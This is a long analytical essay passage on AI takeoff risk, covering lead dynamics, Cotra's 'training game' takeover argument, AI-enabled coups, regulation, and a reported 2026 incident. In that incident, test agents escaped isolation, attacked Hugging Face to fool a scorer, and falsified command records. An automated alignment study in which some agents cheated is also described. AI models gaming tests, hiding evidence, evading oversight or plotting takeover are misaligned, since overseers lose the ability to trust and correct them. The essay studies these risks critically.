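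The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot observe each other's AI progress reliably enough for this to work. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spying on most companies would be easy, since a single flaw in office software or phones could be enough. But access to a company's messages may not be enough to judge its progress. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic with the company's help, and its team still disagreed about whether progress had doubled.

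Sabotage also needs a clear trigger. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack that everyone could see, but companies hand research over to AI gradually, so no single day marks the start of a takeoff. A state that acted too early could cause a war over a harmless project. In a hard takeoff, a state might have only weeks to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. The threat of sabotage could also make the security dilemma worse, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects.

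Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that this deterrence already exists. There is little sign of it in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work because of their own incidents, and neither cited fear of sabotage. Successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure, so outsiders can't be sure that none has taken place, but sabotage that its victim mistakes for an accident doesn't deter anyone.

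### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. The case shows that a project can continue after the fear that started it is gone. It doesn't prove that momentum alone is enough, because the war with Japan gave the Americans another reason to continue. An AI race might likewise continue after officials learned that the rival was far behind.

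The same scientists also checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors date this worry to after Germany's defeat, but the physicist Edward Teller raised it in 1942, three years before the test, which left time for an answer. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations showed that burning air would lose energy faster than it could produce it. The scientists did this work in secret, so secrecy does not always prevent people from finding a danger, at least when the project employs many of the world's best specialists.

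The physicists could calculate the answer because they understood the main reactions involved. Nobody can calculate whether an AI system's successor will keep the goals its developers intended, so expert estimates of the danger depend largely on judgement and range from negligible to very high. Even weapons physicists sometimes miscalculated. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

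The bomb's designers also faced the question once, before a single test, whereas a company automates its research step by step. They could stop after the explosion and study the results, because the bomb could not design another one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep their risk tolerance near Compton's limit of three in a million. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times higher. Nobody can currently show that a programme of fully automated AI research stays below that limit, so a government that took it seriously would have to wait for better science, however close its rival seemed to be.

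## Would the first organisation keep its lead?

A company racing for a market and a government racing for better weapons both assume that whoever starts a takeoff will own the results. If rivals could catch up within months, the first organisation would have taken the same risks to gain much less. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the first organisation would keep its lead on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

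### Hanson's tool company

Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can help improve one another. It plans to keep almost all the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade anyone that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

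The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start and was using its own tools to improve them, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

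Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The winner pulls away if a design depends on a few crucial choices, or if one win makes the next more likely. Rivals stay close if they can learn about each other's work, follow common standards and buy from one another. He thought farming and industry produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. According to a summary of his later views by the research group AI Impacts, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, so it should improve through many small gains.

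### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky thought AI would differ from every earlier tool because it could improve the process that was improving it. Evolution produced better animals, but the animals almost never changed how evolution worked. People produced better technology with brains that stayed the same. He concluded in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that an AI rewriting its own methods would either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively. Anything in between would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

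Yudkowsky gave several reasons why one project might suddenly leave the others behind. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. If it seized poorly defended computers across the internet, or rented many machines, the same software could progress far faster. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which doesn't change the physics but can start a chain reaction. He expected another jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

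He also pointed out that computing power is harder to share than an idea. Many people can use the same good design, but an AI that had taken over the internet's spare machines could keep other AI systems off them.

### How the record bears on the debate

Events since 2008 support Hanson on leaks. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Today's frontier developers use related designs, recruit from the same pool of researchers and depend on a few chip makers. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that improves by rewriting its own code. Current models fit fairly well with a commenter's objection on *Hard Takeoff* that the code would probably be small and already efficient, and that most of the "mind" would consist of learned connections that are hard to redesign.

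Hanson's view of intelligence has held up less well. One general method, training a large network on a lot of text, produced models that write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. These models have replaced many specialised programs. Yudkowsky later admitted that deep learning had advanced earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson, but the generality of the results fits Yudkowsky's side better.

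Neither man's account fits the present loop especially well. A doubling of the pace, with people still directing most of the work, is somewhere between a fizzle and an explosion, a range that Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system was unlikely to fall in. This does not refute him, because he expected the real explosion only once AI could do AI theory as well as people do.

His sudden gain in computing power also looks harder to get than it did in 2008. The largest models run on specialised chips in data centres, so taking over ordinary computers would not help much. A company can rent more machines, but at short notice it may have to pay far more for them, as Anthropic did.

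### What three months is worth

A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader is moving. Suppose a rival is three months behind, which at the old pace means three months of progress. If the leader's research becomes ten times faster, the leader does thirty months of old-pace work in three months. A rival that follows the same path three months later then stays thirty months of old-pace progress behind for as long as the leader keeps up its speed.

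The gap is smaller if the rival gets the same speed-up sooner, perhaps by copying the method. Each month of delay adds nine months of progress to the gap, because the leader makes ten months' progress while the rival makes one:

| When the rival also becomes ten times faster | Lasting gap in old-pace progress | Lasting gap in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 months | 9 days |
| After 1 month | 12 months | about 5 weeks |
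| After 3 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| After 6 months | 57 months | nearly 6 months |

If the rival never speeds up, the gap grows by nine months of progress every month, and after a year it exceeds nine years.

The example assumes that the leader keeps progressing at ten times the old pace. If the leader kept accelerating, the same delay in calendar time would put the rival further and further behind in progress. Ord therefore thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine go further and expect even a small lead to become impossible to close. But if the leader reached a limit, the rival would eventually reach it too. In the second row of the table, it would do so five weeks later.

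Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Amadori and colleagues. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while its rivals kept to the old pace, it would have gained a year of progress on them. Yet in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing closely with Anthropic's models. Either Anthropic's rivals sped up as well, or part of its faster progress went into catching up with them.

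### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of other companies' models for about a year after its release in March 2023. First place has since changed hands among several developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index from OpenAI in November 2025, and less than a year later the main contest was between OpenAI and Anthropic. So far the lead has not grown by itself, although for most of that time AI was doing much less of the research than it does now.

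Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. A rival could use one to automate some of its own research even if it had never trained a frontier model. But that lag is measured against released models. Anthropic also had newer ones in internal use, so open-weight models were probably further behind the best existing ones.

Researchers carry what they know from one employer to another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Rivals also learn a good deal from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several mathematics and coding tests, and published its weights and an account of its method. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had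 trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

Rivals can also steal what a company does not publish. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. During a takeoff, a stolen model, like a seized one, would soon be out of date. But if it could do AI research, and the thief had enough compute to run many copies, the thief's own research might speed up too. That could move a rival from the third row of the table to the second.

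Rivals have caught up quickly in a period when companies were selling their best models and their staff could change jobs freely. A company that believed it was starting a takeoff could stop publishing, keep its newest model inside the company and pay people enough to stay. Past catch-up may therefore be a less reliable guide to a takeoff, the case that matters most. Secrecy would not, however, stop theft by someone already inside the company.

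### Sharing can speed up the whole field

Leaks narrow the leader's advantage, but they can also make everyone faster. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies this with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures how much further improvement each small improvement in AI produces. To calculate it, Burtsev takes the gain in research productivity that better AI would bring if nothing got in the way, multiplies it by the share that survives testing, training and deployment, and divides by the rate at which progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

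This is close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues derived, but Burtsev also applies it to a group of organisations that learn from one another. Suppose an improvement of 100 units at either of two laboratories leads to an improvement of 70 in that laboratory's next generation, so that the effect would fade if it worked alone. Suppose each laboratory also passes on enough to give the other 40. An improvement of 100 in one laboratory then becomes 70 there and 40 in the other, or 110 in total, and the next round brings 121, so the two laboratories together are self-amplifying.

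A takeoff could therefore begin across an industry without any one company controlling it. An observer who measured each company's internal feedback loop separately could miss the takeoff.

Burtsev compares three arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, open competitors each start below it but share a great deal. The third has rival blocs of countries that put in more effort but share less evenly and take longer to absorb one another's advances. The figures for human-level and vastly superhuman AI are years from 2026, and the last column gives the interval between the two:

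| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | Human-level AI | Vastly superhuman AI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 years |
| Open competition | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 years |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 years |

The rival blocs reach human-level AI first because they work hardest. The open competitors then overtake them with a third less effort, because each improvement spreads among them. Among the closed laboratories, the leader gradually pulls further ahead as differences in the strength of their internal feedback loops add up over successive generations.

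These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative, and he sets the timescale by assuming that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Openness is an advantage in the model partly because he gives the open competitors strong links and the closed laboratories weak ones. Nobody has measured how much of one company's progress reaches another. Burtsev also fixes the links in advance, but a real company could stop sharing once it thought it was winning.

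All three transitions take years, so none is a hard takeoff. In a separate run for a single development effort, Burtsev made the feedback five times as strong as in the scenario behind the three arrangements, and the transition took less than six months.

In another version, hardware limits the use of better software. Burtsev supposes that vastly superhuman AI needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that the supply of compute grows by about 28% a year. If the world had twice the compute needed for human-level AI when it reached that level, the supply would take almost 16 years to grow enough, while the software in his reference scenario would be ready in 12. The 28% looks low compared with recent growth in compute for AI. A leader with better software might still have to wait for new buildings and power stations.

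### Turning a lead into a decisive strategic advantage

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to turn better AI into money, cyber power, weapons or factories before its rivals caught up. Money alone would help it greatly in its own market but much less elsewhere. Even Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. To dominate the wider economy, a company would have to enter one industry after another, as Hanson's UberTool planned to. It could do this quickly in software, but most other industries would require premises, equipment and permits.

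Cyber power is the fastest route because it needs no factories. But a cyberattack meant to disarm a nuclear state would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a full rehearsal, against isolated systems and submarines at sea. If it disabled 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. Slowing down rival AI projects would be a more practical use, and could turn a lead of months into one of years.

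New weapons take longer. According to Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise its output of advanced Patriot interceptors within seven years from about 600 a year to 2,000. Those interceptors cannot stop intercontinental missiles, and even if they could, making 1,000 for each of 300 missiles would take 150 years at the higher rate.

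Aschenbrenner's factories would have to be built first, which could take years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944. The chip maker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Superhuman AI might shorten such projects considerably by planning them better and directing robots, though someone would have to build the robots first.

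MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, followed by a rapid expansion of industry. They also stress that research relying on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, and that people would still need time to understand what had changed. If technology moved ten times faster than people could adapt, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This would affect the leader's own generals and managers as well as its rivals.

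A monopoly on a powerful weapon has not always been enough to keep a lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one it had built with help from spies inside the American project. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and it did not stop the Soviet programme. American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to attack, so we can't tell from this case what a more ruthless government would have done.

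An organisation three months ahead of its rivals and designing ten times faster could do thirty months' worth of design work before they caught up, but it would have only three months to build anything from it. The lead would be more useful to a government that already had many drones, missiles and sensors, because it could improve them with new software. A company without an army would have to start with what it could do through computers.

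## How would such a takeoff become a catastrophe?

A takeoff would become a catastrophe only if something else went wrong while outsiders could not respond. The developer could lose control of its AI, the people who run the AI could use it to seize power, or states could go to war over it. An organisation could also start a takeoff, keep its lead and do no harm. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

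Speed makes all of these harder to stop, because many defences depend on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity, where both sides work in software and can move at similar speeds.

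### How ordinary training could produce an AI that seeks power

Karnofsky's story of well-meaning managers rests on an argument that his colleague Ajeya Cotra made in her 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people. Magma then gives it tasks from programming to business advice and rewards results that human judges like. Developers were already using all of these methods, so Magma needs only a larger model and harder tasks.

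Cotra assumes that Magma, a hypothetical AI company, keeps building stronger models and does not stop before they could defeat humanity. She also assumes that its training method is enough to produce an AI that can advance science on its own. Her third assumption is that Magma works hard on everyday safety, such as preventing offensive answers, but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She wanted to see what would happen if nobody took special care, and did not claim that companies would be this careless.

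Alex would understand that it was a model in training, because an AI cannot automate AI research without knowing how training works. It would also learn what its judges like and where they make mistakes. When a judge was wrong about a fact, Alex would get more reward by agreeing than by telling the truth, and when judges could not see the harm done by a quick fix, it would get more by using one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Better judges, safety tests and penalties for lying would remove many of the tricks, but as long as a few still worked, complete honesty would get slightly less reward than looking honest.

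In the laboratory this does limited harm, like students flattering a teacher. The danger grows when Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research, including research that makes Alex faster and more numerous. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff could judge the work only by crude signs, such as whether profits were rising. Eventually Alex could get more reward by seizing the machines that record it than by pleasing the people who set it.

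Magma might catch an early attempt and punish it, but Cotra expects this to teach Alex to wait for a better chance. Suppose Alex averages a reward of 0.7 while people are in control and would get the maximum of 1 after a successful takeover. If a failed takeover earned it 0, an attempt would raise its expected reward only if the chance of success was above 70%. If Magma set the penalty for failure at −2, that threshold would rise to 90%, and at −9 to 97%. A heavier penalty would delay the attempt, but an Alex that maximised expected reward would still make it once success was nearly certain.

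### Why the AI need not want profit or victory

In Cotra's argument, the developer's motive matters because it explains why the developer hurries and skips precautions. The AI may not share that motive, because its goals come from its training and may have nothing to do with money or war.

Cotra also considers an Alex that does not care about reward. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Training might likewise leave Alex with a mixture of goals that nobody chose. Whatever those goals were, Alex could pursue them better if people could not retrain it or switch it off. The company's owners would lose control along with everyone else.

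Cotra accepts that Alex might want to help people, but a kind Alex would have had to play the training game as skilfully as a hostile one to earn the same reward, so Magma's tests could not tell them apart. One objection is that few AI systems would be psychopaths, since few people are. She replies that a population would not need to be psychopathic to revolt against near-total control by people with different interests.

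In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained with reward need not come to want the reward, as many arguments of this kind assume, because reward simply strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. Cotra's argument depends only partly on that assumption, since she expects an AI with other goals to seek control too. But it does require the AI in her scenario to have ambitious, long-term goals of some kind, and nobody has shown that training reliably produces them. Her argument is stronger as a reason to distrust good test results than as a prediction of what an AI will want.

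### How one model's flaws could reach the next

Once AI does most of the research, it also prepares training data, grades answers and builds monitoring tools for its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the next model this way. Conitzer says people might approve steps they did not understand because the AI argued that they were safe. He notes that experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software when it labels a defendant high-risk.

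A trait can also spread from one model to another without anyone planning it. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it may matter more between versions of one model than between generations that a company trains from scratch.

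Even careful reviewers would miss a flaw if they had to check enough generations of models. If every new model had one serious hidden flaw and reviewers had a 90% chance of finding it, the chance that they missed at least one over ten generations would be 65%. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, and at that rate ten would take little more than a year.

If people cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, however, a misaligned AI may also be unable to pass its goals on to a successor. It might then have reason to slow the self-improvement loop or to help people find the flaw. This protection would weaken as AI got better at alignment research, because the same skill would help it pass its goals on.

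### When the people in charge seize power

An AI that does exactly what its operators want removes the danger of a machine takeover, but everyone else then depends on the operators. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how people who control such systems could use them to seize power. Seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent special forces to take the Russian parliament building, but the officers would not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader with enough capable AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

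Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military and administrative AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Insiders at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve all their users. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

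A takeoff inside one organisation would make the last two easier. Insiders would have the best models first, and an AI that builds its successors could pass on a hidden loyalty as well as a flaw. Chan and colleagues suggest that the insiders could target key officials with persuasion. If the state had already automated its main functions, the insiders would need the consent of even fewer people.

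The Pentagon's demand for models that rarely refuse also matters because a model that would not help with an illegal order would do some of what the Soviet officers did. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models not to assist coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several independent bodies. But an AI cannot always tell a coup from a lawful emergency, so it might also refuse a legitimate order.

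No developer is known to have hidden such a loyalty in a model. The argument rests on the history of coups and on what future systems might do. Founders have voting control at Anthropic and SpaceX, but that is common in technology companies and is not evidence of a plot. Chan and colleagues also note that rivals might obtain similar AI soon enough to keep any one group in check. Spreading the technology would help against a coup but could put dangerous models in more hands, while a single state project would have the opposite effects.

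### War before the takeoff ends

A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such wars can happen even when both sides would be better off with a deal. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cause each side losses worth 10. Each can expect 40 on average from fighting, so both should accept an equal split of 50 each.

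Now suppose one state's takeoff will soon raise its chance of winning a war to 95%. The other state would then expect −5 from fighting (5 minus the cost of 10), so the stronger state could leave it with nothing. The stronger state might promise to keep sharing, but nobody could enforce the promise. The weaker state may therefore prefer to fight at once, while it can still expect 40. When power shifts over decades, the rising state has time to offer concessions and build trust, but a hard takeoff would leave it months at most.

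The calculation changes if war costs more. If it cost each side 60, fighting at once would give the weaker state −10, and it would do better to accept defeat. Nuclear weapons raise the cost at least that much, which may explain why the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear state that feared a takeoff would be more likely to try sabotage than open attack, but its rival might mistake the sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

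Officials could also react to an attack that never happened. In November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's suggestion that "SI" might be responsible, but said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Officials and the companies found no evidence of malicious activity. The aviation failure was linked to a router installation and JPMorgan's to a software bug. Similar confusion during a takeoff could be much more dangerous if officials suspected an enemy.

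Weapons that armed forces use too early could start or widen a war without anyone deciding to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, largely automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, but an automated system built for speed might have acted on it. A takeoff would increase the pressure to use weapons early, because a weapon that took a year to test might be several generations out of date by the end.

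### The Hugging Face attack and other incidents of 2026

Of these dangers, only loss of control has much direct evidence from 2026. In July OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, and intended about 1,200 agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and got online. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

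METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. One of them, Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected the agents to be stealing answers to their tests, but they already had a way to get them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it.

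Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same trick would mislead a person reading the record. The examples investigators found were small and fairly obvious, and they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. For about a week, Hugging Face therefore knew more about the attack than OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out.

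Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 31 July 2026). Human error partly caused these breaches. In some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left a route to the real internet. A security manager who made this point in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* concluded that instructions to a model cannot make up for weak barriers around it.

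By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, and it may partly reflect a more thorough search.

The incidents support parts of Cotra's 2022 argument. Agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, separate copies cooperated, and some tampered with the evidence. They were only trying to pass a test, and needed no goal of making money or winning. Cotra thinks the attack was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and slowly gain control of its research.

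Her estimate is a judgement, and she already held a theory that the evidence fitted. Commenters on her post asked how agents could get from hacking to physical power, and one suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. There is also no sign that they tried to survive after the test or gain lasting power. OpenAI had asked them to find security flaws and was running them under reduced safeguards, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those conditions are very different from the ones a customer's chatbot works under.

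Much stronger systems could be safer or more dangerous than these. Developers learn from incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work to improve safeguards. But fewer incidents in 2027 could mean either that the fixes had worked or that the models had become better at avoiding detection. Cotra made this point in 2022, warning that both sides could cite the same evidence for years. And no one can safely test whether an AI would take over by giving it a real chance to do so.

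Dario Amodei gave a more specific warning in September, writing that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast from the head of a company, though he has access to unreleased models.

Oversight may also be getting harder. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations have generally become harder to oversee. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Both assessments could be right, because the rating applies to one model under present conditions. In a takeoff, the company would replace that model within weeks or months, and its own research might already depend on a newer one.

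### Could AI do the safety research too?

Safety work might keep pace with a takeoff if AI sped it up too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study involving Anthropic, tested part of this idea. The researchers asked AI agents to train ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the model's scores on several safety tests.

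Each score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method had closed. A method that raised a model's rate of safe behaviour from 60% to 80% would score one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

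The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the people.

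In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a broad safety audit. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. If so few examples can improve a stronger model this much, a reliable AI researcher could make models safer, but a flawed one might need only a few thousand examples to damage a model, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

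Chen and colleagues' agents were not fully reliable either, and 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues did not report any method produced by cheating as a success. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

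The main limitation is that the agents need a fault they can measure. An AI that played the training game would do well on the same tests, so improving its scores would not show whether it was safe. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning that companies use to make models more capable. They expect some serious faults to appear only during work that lasts for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

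Conitzer thinks that if AI did all the alignment research, building that AI would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right before they understood the problems it would face. Better experiments might not remove this difficulty. He calls relying on this approach a "Hail Mary", although he thinks it would be better than nothing if companies went ahead anyway. His impression is that even people who are passionate about automating alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

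## What can outsiders see, and what can they stop?

If a company's safety work fell behind, someone outside would have to notice in time and have the power to step in. Most AI rules start to apply when a company puts a product on the market. A takeoff would probably begin earlier, in a model that only the developer's staff use, or possibly in a classified programme. According to the newsletter *AI Isn't Just Improving*, 17 of the 25 researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed for a 2026 paper expected companies and governments to keep more of the advanced coding and AI research systems for their own use.

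### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act excludes most AI development inside companies and defence contractors. Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service.

The EU AI Act requires much more of companies that sell their models in Europe. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models easily exceed. It must then assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Most frontier developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets firmer deadlines for these reports,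 from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

Lawyers can dispute whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company's staff use for months before its release. The European Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and under the Act a company that begins using its own system in the EU has put it into service. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides. Under any reading, the Act probably wouldn't cover a model that its developer trained and used only in the United States.

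Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The company would lose customers, but its researchers in California could go on using the model to build the next one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic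 risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A takeoff that lasted ten weeks could start just after one summary and finish before the next. Each company also chooses what its summaries assess, because California does not list the figures it wants. Chan and colleagues criticize current reporting rules in general for the same reason. Kwon and Casper (2026) add, in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, that a one-time check misses the changes a developer makes to a system afterwards.

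The attack on Hugging Face shows that the definition of an incident is open to interpretation. Nobody was hurt or killed, so the attack would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some records, but the clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skill is one. If the attack counted, OpenAI's 15 days to report it ran out in early August, about three weeks after Hugging Face shut out the last agents. The state keeps such reports confidential.

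The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The compute threshold may also become outdated. In a software-driven takeoff, models improve without more compute, so a company could train a better successor with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties attached to frontier models might not cover it.

SB 53 gives some legal weight to promises that used to be voluntary, because a large developer must follow the framework it has published. If Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress without taking the security measures its policy requires at that point, California's attorney general could sue. The company may change the policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

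New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026. Late changes brought the act close to California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

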